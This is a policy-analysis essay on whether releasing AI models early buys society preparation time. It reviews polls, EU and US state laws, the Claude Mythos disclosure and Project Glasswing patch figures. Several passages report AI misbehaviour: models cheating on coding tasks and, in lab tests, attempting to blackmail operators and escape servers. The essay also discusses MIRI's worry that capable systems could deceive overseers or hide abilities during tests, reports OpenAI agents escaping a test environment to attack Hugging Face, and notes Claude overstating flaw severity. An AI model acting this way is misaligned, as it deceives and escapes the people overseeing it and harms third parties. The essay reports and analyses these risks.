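The reaction to GPT-5 does show that people can miss progress when models are released in small steps. OpenAI had released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old. ChatGPT had astonished people in 2022 partly because most of them had never used anything like it. Many of GPT-5's improvements were also in difficult mathematics, science and programming, which someone asking for a recipe would not notice.

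Robert Trager favours minor changes between releases, which make it easier for developers to trace a new problem to its cause. But people are least likely to notice minor changes. A company that releases models more often may therefore learn more about them while giving the public a weaker warning. Governments can avoid part of this problem by following test results over several years, or by requiring companies to report what they expect their next models to do.

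### Do lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones?

Even if people took every release seriously and learned all they could from it, the lessons might be wrong for much stronger systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, has raised this objection for years. A recent version appears in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's.

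Developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still correct it, as they normally can with a weak system. A system clever enough to deceive its overseers or get around its security measures could fail without anyone noticing until it was too late. Success in correcting weak systems, however often repeated, would be little evidence that developers could correct that one. This resembles the booster engineers' objection in 1986 that a record of warm launches could not show what would happen in the cold.

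MIRI supports this with earlier statements from OpenAI. OpenAI had written that its methods relied on human supervision, that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". In 2015 Altman doubted that measures such as keeping computers off the internet would prevent anything but accidents.

OpenAI's reply depends on its view that progress is continuous. If it is, developers can find out at each stage which methods are starting to fail, and use current systems to help supervise the next ones. OpenAI hopes AI will eventually help solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, but acknowledges that this is "not yet proven".

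MIRI responds that continuous progress need not be slow. In AI forecasting, "continuous" usually means that progress follows the existing trend, and OpenAI expects the world to change more within a few years than it has since the 1500s. People could predict such a change and still have no time to respond.

Steady progress can also have sudden consequences. A river may rise by a centimetre an hour, but the town behind the levee stays dry until the water reaches the top. An AI system's ability to deceive people could improve just as steadily, and the important change would come when it became good enough to succeed. Developers who measured that ability regularly might see the point approaching. That possibility is the best argument for OpenAI's approach, but the argument holds only if a capable system can't hide its abilities during the tests.

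The objection is strongest for lessons about controlling AI. It is weaker for many of the measures society would take. For example, backup power in a hospital is useful whether a criminal using a chatbot or a much more capable AI causes the blackout. Practice with weak systems can prepare people for moderately stronger ones, but MIRI has good reason to doubt that it would prepare anyone for a superintelligence trying to defeat them.

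### Warning shots

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident bad enough to alarm people but limited enough for them to recover from. Many people expect one and hope that governments will act when it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue against relying on this in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They expect any warning shot to come from a fairly weak system, since a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt and let people stop it. This would make the incident easy to misread. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that bad people were the real danger and that defending against them required building stronger AI quickly.

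Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people are already getting used to the warning signs. Models have cheated on programming tasks, and in laboratory tests they have tried to blackmail their operators and escape from their servers. A decade earlier, some people had expected such behaviour to make the whole world take notice. But because it happened rarely and in artificial settings, most people dismissed it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the next, slightly more competent attempt to seem familiar. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The effect resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, though here the public may be right that many of the early cases were harmless.

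Their most useful point is that people need to be ready before a shock comes. NASA recovered from the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts, because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the likely cause. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous in laboratories, even though many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have started it. AI developers usually can't trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause as NASA's engineers did with the fire.

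Some writers on AI safety are more hopeful. Today's models are very good at some things and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities, try something alarming and fail. Companies also replace their models often, which could push a model with its own goals to act before it was strong enough to succeed. These writers agree that people should decide in advance how to respond.

A shock can also push governments in an unhelpful direction. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by racing harder. It passed a major education law within a year and tripled the National Science Foundation's budget by 1959. It could move quickly partly because the foundation already existed and its supporters had been asking for more money since the 1940s. An AI incident that seemed to show a rival country's progress could also push a government to race harder.

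South Korea was badly prepared for MERS and did most of its useful preparation for the next outbreak afterwards, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far if they mean that only people who have already prepared can benefit from a warning shot. But South Korea had time to do this because the next dangerous virus happened to take nearly five years to arrive. AI companies release new models every few months, so a government that began drafting its first law after a serious incident might still be drafting it when a much more capable system appeared.

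## What did society do with the time after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the claim that early release buys preparation time can now be checked against four years of evidence. Attention and unfinished action are easy to overcount as preparation. People who tell a pollster they are worried about AI are paying attention, and a parliament that debates a bill has started a protective action. That action is finished only when the law is in force, and the law must also fit the danger that arrives.

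In April 2026, 40 months after ChatGPT, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That month is a useful checkpoint for society's preparations, because only measures already in place could help with the first model of this kind.

### What the public thinks

Americans became more concerned about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still about half in 2025.

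People also started using ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's latest survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), reports that the share of American adults who use it rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026. Pew changed the question in 2026, so the second increase is less certain than the first, but the overall trend is clear.

People have not become more comfortable with AI as they have grown familiar with it, although research on near misses might suggest they would. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet the youngest adults are the most pessimistic. Among those under 30, 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

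Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The share was 63% in Pew's February survey and 71% in early May, according to YouGov (2026). In a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, it was 64% overall, 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026).

Between the February and September polls, Anthropic disclosed Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked another company, but these figures show no sign that either event made more people think AI was moving too fast. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said AI was moving too fast, so if anything the share fell by September. Most people inclined to worry about the pace of AI were probably worried already.

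Examples of people doing something about AI are harder to find. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Many people seem to be leaving the problem to the government even though they doubt it can manage it.

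*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. This vote is probably the most consequential thing the American public has done about AI so far, but it will protect people only if the new Congress does something useful.

### Laws and institutions

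Governments set up new bodies faster than they passed laws. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's grew out of a £100 million taskforce that ministers had created that spring.

| Event | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the US announce AI safety institutes | November 2023 | 11 |
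| The EU's AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 37 |
| *Anthropic discloses Claude Mythos Preview* | *April 2026* | *40* |
| The EU can enforce its duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 49 |
| The EU's rules for many high-risk uses begin | December 2027 | 60 |

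#### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT influenced what went into the final law. Negotiators spent much of 2023 arguing about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the Act gives developers of these models separate duties. They must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

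Those duties began in August 2025, but the law did not let the Commission enforce them until a year later. The code of practice that explains how to comply was about two months late. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

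Few people are assigned to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. National governments had also fallen behind. Each was supposed to name a contact point for enforcing the Act by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *EU AI Regulation Enters a Phase of "Substantive Enforcement"* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the business news site Yicai.

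The EU also postponed some of the AI Act's rules. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Rules for many of these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment moved them to December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission correctly argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

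The European Commission proposed the amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and it took effect just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers fast-tracked it to take effect before the original deadline in August. The EU can therefore change its AI law within a year when it faces a fixed deadline, but ChatGPT's release set no such deadline.

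#### California and New York

California's path shows where the time went. A state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September. Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Of the 37 months between ChatGPT's release and the day SB 53 took effect:

- about 14 passed before anyone introduced the first full bill
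- about 20 went on deciding what the law should be
- about three separated the governor's signature from the law's start

Society spent nearly all the lead time noticing the risk, believing it was real and deciding what to do. Carrying out the resulting law was quick, partly because it requires so little. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which most of them could do with existing staff.

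New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes how Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with its sponsors. She signed the act that December and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the changes brought the act closer to California's law, though New York added some of its own provisions on incident response and oversight.

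The final version of the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's main duties.

In December 2025, however, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

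#### What was ready by April 2026

When Anthropic disclosed Mythos, California's law had been in force for three months, and New York's would not take effect for another nine. European duties for general-purpose models were already law, but the Commission could not enforce them until August. Britain had an institute that could test models.

These measures have some value, but most of them help people see danger coming rather than protect them from it. Publishing a safety procedure, for example, doesn't patch a hospital's computers. Transparency laws will reduce harm only if someone acts on what they reveal. The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market is an exception, but it came after Mythos and the Commission has not yet used it.

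### Schools and work

Schools had to react within weeks, because students could use ChatGPT to write essays. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later. Teacher training came more slowly. RAND, a research organisation, found that the share of US school districts that had trained teachers to use AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later.

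The ban was only a reaction, since students could still use ChatGPT on their phones. The training might count as protection for students' education if it shows teachers how to set work that students can't hand to a chatbot. But RAND's figure also covers training in how to plan lessons with a chatbot, which is adopting a product.

The same distinction applies at work. The share of Americans who used AI in their jobs every day rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), while the share who never did fell from 58% to 45%. Learning to use AI may protect someone's job for a while, but not if their employer decides it needs fewer workers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

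Protecting those people would take measures such as wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paying job. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, proposes this in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with tax incentives for employers to keep staff and grants for retraining. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, he was still asking governments to collect better data on how many jobs AI was displacing.

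#### The fall in computer science enrolment

The clearest measured change in education is that fewer Americans are studying computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate computing programmes and 27% in graduate ones, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly.

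Students who recently turned away from computer science may have been protecting themselves, because they saw that AI could write code and expected fewer jobs for junior programmers. But the timing makes it less clear that they were responding to AI releases. Computer science was one of the fastest-growing subjects until recently, so students kept choosing it for some time after ChatGPT showed that it could program. They may instead have been reacting to news that graduates couldn't find work, in which case they acted after other people had already been harmed.

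AI is probably not the only cause. Technology companies laid off many people in 2022 and 2023 after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Graduate programmes in computer science also depend on international students, so tighter visa rules may explain part of the steeper fall there.

Whether switching subjects protects a student depends on the job market when they graduate, around 2030 for someone who started in 2026. If AI takes over office work generally, a student who moves from computer science to accounting has gained little. Society might even be worse off, because it will need people who understand software well enough to check and secure what AI produces. The fall in enrolment shows that people can change expensive, long-term plans because of AI, though the new plans may not protect them.

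### Which events change policy?

Political scientists have studied why governments act on some problems but leave others alone for years. In 1984 John Kingdon described problems, proposed solutions and politics as three streams that usually flow separately. When they meet, a window opens in which a new policy can pass. Officials may learn about a problem from changes in statistics or from feedback on existing programmes, but it often takes what Kingdon called a focusing event, such as a disaster, to get their attention.

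Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that:

- happens suddenly
- is fairly rare
- does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible
- affects a particular place or group of people
- becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time

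He called such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 got a lot of attention. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to slower crises. It compared how often members of Congress and the *New York Times* mentioned infectious diseases between 1995 and 2020 with the number of cases. Only SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on mentions by both. The paper suggests sorting crises by how fast the evidence builds up and how long the effects last.

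Evidence that builds slowly can still lead to preparation. Bird flu never became a human pandemic in the 2000s, but the possibility that it would led American policymakers to reorganise how they would manage a health emergency and to revise the law on vaccine liability. Governments facing this kind of evidence mostly prepare to cope with the hazard rather than change the conditions that produce it.

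DeLeo and colleagues also warn against treating new laws as proof that a government has learned something. By autumn 2020, Congress had passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19. They funded tests, treatment and economic relief, but none was designed to prevent another pandemic.

### Three kinds of signal about AI

Governments have now had three kinds of signal about the dangers of AI. Companies have released dozens of models to the public since 2022. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a dangerous capability in a model it was holding back. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

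| Birkland's criteria | Public releases | Mythos disclosure | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | ChatGPT was; most later ones were not | Yes | Yes |
| Rare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Rarely in an obvious way | Reveals possible harm | Both |
| Affects a particular group | No | Mainly people who run or maintain software | One company, and anyone who relies on it |
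| Public and officials learn together | Yes | Broadly | Broadly, after the company confirmed it |

Public releases work mostly as indicators, because each new model is a little better than the last and the evidence builds up over years. Governments responded as DeLeo and colleagues would expect for a problem of this kind. They set up testing institutes and passed disclosure laws, which help them cope with dangerous models, but did little to change how companies develop AI.

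ChatGPT was an exception, because its success was sudden and nearly everyone heard about it within weeks. But it was a popular product, so it attracted investors and competitors as well as regulators, whereas a disaster seldom makes people want more of what caused it.

The Mythos disclosure meets most of Birkland's criteria even though nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could use the model. It gave governments a specific danger to think about and gave defenders of important software early access through Project Glasswing. By June, six months after the order against state laws, Amodei was thanking the Trump administration for an executive order that moved "incrementally" towards a greater role for government in AI. He also said that many policymakers were more open to acting. He had an interest in saying so, since Anthropic had made the disclosure and was promoting its own legislative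 proposal.

Even so, the disclosure did not stop laws from getting weaker. In July, three months later, the EU finalized a delay to its rules for high-risk uses of AI. Those rules mostly cover matters such as unfair hiring, so Mythos was not a direct reason to keep them on schedule. But it evidently did not make European lawmakers reluctant to delay AI rules in general.

OpenAI, the company responsible for the Hugging Face incident, responded quickly. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, Altman says that its releases will probably now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". OpenAI had already slowed the release of its next model, Astra, and was rewriting its safety rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation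 could catch up, but that Trump opposed one because he feared China would gain an advantage.

Altman told Axios that his caution came from the general speed of progress and from models becoming superhuman in many of their abilities. He did not want to attribute it to one incident. If his account is right, OpenAI might have slowed down anyway.

The incident was embarrassing for Europe. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Those powers took effect within days or weeks of the incident, but only because lawmakers had set the date two years earlier. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about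 reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The two events of 2026 got fast responses, but apart from OpenAI's own delay, these were mainly statements, proposals and requests for information. There has been little time for anything else. If Congress moved as fast as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass a law prompted by Mythos in about September 2027 and one prompted by the Hugging Face incident in December 2027.

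Both events and releases can matter. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that windows for new policy rarely open after a single event, and tend to open after several events have built up experience of the problem. An official who had never used a chatbot might have dismissed the claims about Mythos as science fiction.

### Were policymakers hard to persuade?

Amodei writes that until the spring of 2026 it was difficult to convince most policymakers and companies that AI needed anything other than a laissez-faire approach. People who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app. He thinks this changed when the evidence of AI's power and risks became "undeniable", with Mythos as the main example.

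The record partly supports him. The US federal government still opposed AI regulation in December 2025, and New York cut the penalties in its AI law only weeks before Anthropic disclosed Mythos. Even the laws that passed mainly required disclosure.

Many policymakers were persuaded before the Mythos disclosure. Britain had a testing institute in 2023, and the EU adopted binding rules in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when the most capable models were far weaker than Mythos, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei's essay lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported before the disclosure.

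The companies were also part of the reason stronger laws didn't pass. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Amodei had mixed feelings about it, and explains in the essay that Anthropic preferred transparency at that stage because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Rules written too early might have required much pointless work and missed the real dangers. This position was reasonable, but it means policymakers who hesitated in 2024 were partly following expert advice.

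If Amodei is mostly right, his account is a problem for the claim that early release gives society time to prepare. More than three years of public releases didn't convince most policymakers, but a model that the public couldn't use did. He also worries that their first steps are "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". Policymakers would then have spent most of the lead time coming to believe the warning.

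### Is slow adaptation a good thing?

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that changing people's behaviour is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he admitted that he still handles his email by hand, although he has an AI tool that could do it.

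Three years after ChatGPT, fewer than a quarter of American workers used AI in their jobs every day. Part of the reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026), is that a business has to change its software, data access rules, budgets and what its employees do before it can rely on a new model.

Altman welcomes this inertia because he thinks it will make the transition "smoother and slower". He is probably right about some harms. AI can't replace a company's accountants until the company reorganises its accounts department, so anything that delays the reorganisation also gives the accountants more time.

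Slow adaptation protects people from disruption that comes through their own institutions, but it makes them more vulnerable to harms that don't depend on their adopting AI. A criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital that has never used AI, and the hospital still has to find money, get approval and retrain staff before it can improve its defences.

Altman had seemed less relaxed about this eight months earlier, in December 2025, when he told a television interviewer that he worried about the rate of change and about giving people "time to adapt" (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). The two remarks are compatible, but together they weaken the case for releasing models quickly. If institutions adapt more slowly than OpenAI expected when it planned its releases, they will be able to prepare less between models than OpenAI thought.

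### What earlier releases left behind

Defenders of early release can reply that it is unfair to ask what was finished by April 2026. They can argue that the releases of 2022 to 2025 produced people and institutions that could respond when something serious happened, much as bird flu improved America's plans for a later pandemic caused by a different virus.

There is evidence that society used the time after ChatGPT to prepare. The European Commission could question OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident because the AI Act had given it that power. Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws partly to prepare for a fast reaction later. Britain's AI Security Institute had spent more than two years learning to test models by the time Mythos appeared. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small,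 weakly defended test network. The British government could therefore check some of Anthropic's claims for itself, which no government could have done in 2022.

The case for early release is stronger for ChatGPT than for the releases that followed. Britain announced its institute within a year of ChatGPT's release, but it is hard to name an institution that exists because of, say, the fifth or tenth major model after it. Later releases may have kept officials interested and given testers something to practise on. But the institute tested Mythos without a public release, and it could have tested earlier models the same way.

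We can't tell from any of this how much the release contributed, because we can't see what would have happened without ChatGPT. In the same years, models also became much more capable, companies invested enormous sums, and well-known scientists warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. The EU was already writing its law before the release. ChatGPT also reached most of the world at once, so there is no similar group of countries without it to use as a comparison.

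China is the nearest thing to a comparison, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. Yet China had binding rules on generative AI in force by August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared and a year before the EU's law. This suggests that governments can act on a model that most of their citizens can't officially use. But Chinese companies had launched their own chatbots by then, partly in response to ChatGPT, and China's government already controlled online content and could issue rules without a long parliamentary debate.

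The order of the three signals also makes their effects hard to separate. Mythos and the Hugging Face incident came after years of releases, when models were more dangerous and officials knew more about them. If governments responded faster in 2026, the reason could be the kind of signal, the greater danger or the experience they had gained since 2022. Preparation time depends on how much sooner people started preparing because of a release, but four years of history show only when they started.

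## What did defenders do with a head start on Claude Mythos?

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a field test of lead time in AI. From 7 April 2026, about 50 partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its skill at finding and attacking software flaws. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* describes the partners as technology and finance companies and the Pentagon. They were meant to repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Unlike a chatbot launch, the project gave a warning about a specific hazard to people who knew what to do about it. Outsiders can also count at least some of the work those people finished.

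In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

A flaw stays dangerous until the people who use the software have installed a repair, or patch. Getting there takes five steps:

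1. Someone finds a possible flaw.
2. Someone reproduces it to check that it is real, and judges how serious it is.
3. They report it privately to the program's maintainers.
4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. Users install the patch.

By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes out within that time. This gives users a chance to update before criminals learn how the flaw works.

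Mythos made the first step much faster, but people still did most of the work in the other steps. For example, Mythos found a way to attack wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. A criminal could have forged the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank, and visitors to the fake site would have noticed nothing wrong. The maintainers have fixed wolfSSL, but devices with the old version remain exposed until someone updates them.

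### What the May figures showed

Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results on 22 May, about six weeks after the launch. Mythos had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical.

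Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor bug reports that other people had written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design patches.

Comparing maintainers' 75 patches with the 23,019 flaws understates their progress, because the larger number includes minor flaws and unchecked guesses, while the 75 covers only serious flaws that a maintainer had heard about. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they had heard about. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* wrongly applied the 14% to the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found altogether.

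Most of the 90 days for fixing these flaws also remained. Anthropic expected many more patches soon but acknowledged that its reports were adding work for people who already had too much.

### The dispute over the November figures

In November VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's records marked 217 as fixed, and called this "a staggering failure". Trade press articles repeated the count, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) two days later.

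Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which VulnCheck was using, showed a total of 629 patches for the same date. The figure of 217 comes from the dashboard's ledger, which lists the status of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that the 629 covers every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, even if they didn't reply to the report.

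The two records already differed by September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an earlier post for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September is true of the ledger, but the dashboard's total rose by 208. Outsiders can't easily check the dashboard's total, because Anthropic names a project in the ledger only after the period of secrecy ends.

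The 37,966 findings are also a poor basis for a success rate. They include every crash or suspected flaw that Anthropic's models flagged, before anyone checked it, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Comparing patches with the flaws reported to maintainers makes more sense. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the May totals for flaws of every severity.

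| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers released 532 patches in the 164 days between these dates, or about 100 a month. Anthropic sent them about 640 new reports a month, more than six times as many. At their rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no more arrived. That estimate overstates the backlog, because some reports are wrong or describe flaws that maintainers reasonably decide not to fix, and many were only weeks old.

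VulnCheck also misread the ledger's count of duplicates, which had jumped from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump reflects repeated entries in Anthropic's own records. VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. That worry is still reasonable, because Garrity had identified 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

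### Fixes that nobody counted

The dashboard covers only open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. It leaves out partners' work on their own code, which was probably the larger part of Glasswing. By late May, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

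Mozilla is the clearest case because it published its results. While testing Mythos, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. That was nearly three times as many fixes as Anthropic could count across all its open-source projects a month later.

Some open-source fixes also go unrecorded. Maintainers often repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then uses Claude to search for the patch. In its own tracking, VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. That is about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete, although a CVE entry does not prove that a patch exists.

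Nobody outside the partner companies can say how many flaws they fixed, so the total could be several thousand or much lower. Anthropic and its partners have an interest in letting people assume the higher number.

### How good were the reports?

Maintainers can use their time well only if the reports are accurate. Anthropic's dashboard shows that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The 94.2% also includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

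Claude overstated how serious the flaws were. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Volunteer maintainers therefore have to work out for themselves which of the reports marked urgent can wait.

Experiences varied widely between projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool used by an enormous number of programs, received five "confirmed" findings in May. After hours of checking, his team was left with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports, the team rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. In late October it stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity.

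The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, had the opposite experience. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), he describes receiving 372 reports at one in the morning, each with steps to reproduce the flaw, and finding no false positives among them. But his project promises to fix known flaws within 24 hours, and he maintains more than a million lines of code alone as a hobby. He notes that Mozilla's 271 fixes took over 100 developers about two months.

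So false reports wasted some maintainers' time, but accurate ones also created a lot of work. Anthropic reported in late May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. Anthropic says they were fast mainly because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

#### Schneier's doubts

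In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Schneier was right that outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic couldn't publish the details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it posted a digital fingerprint of each finding it had reported or planned to report. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it said it did, but not that the flaw matters. The small number of patches is less mysterious than Schneier thought, because overloaded maintainers are enough to explain it. His claim about other models fits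 poorly with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

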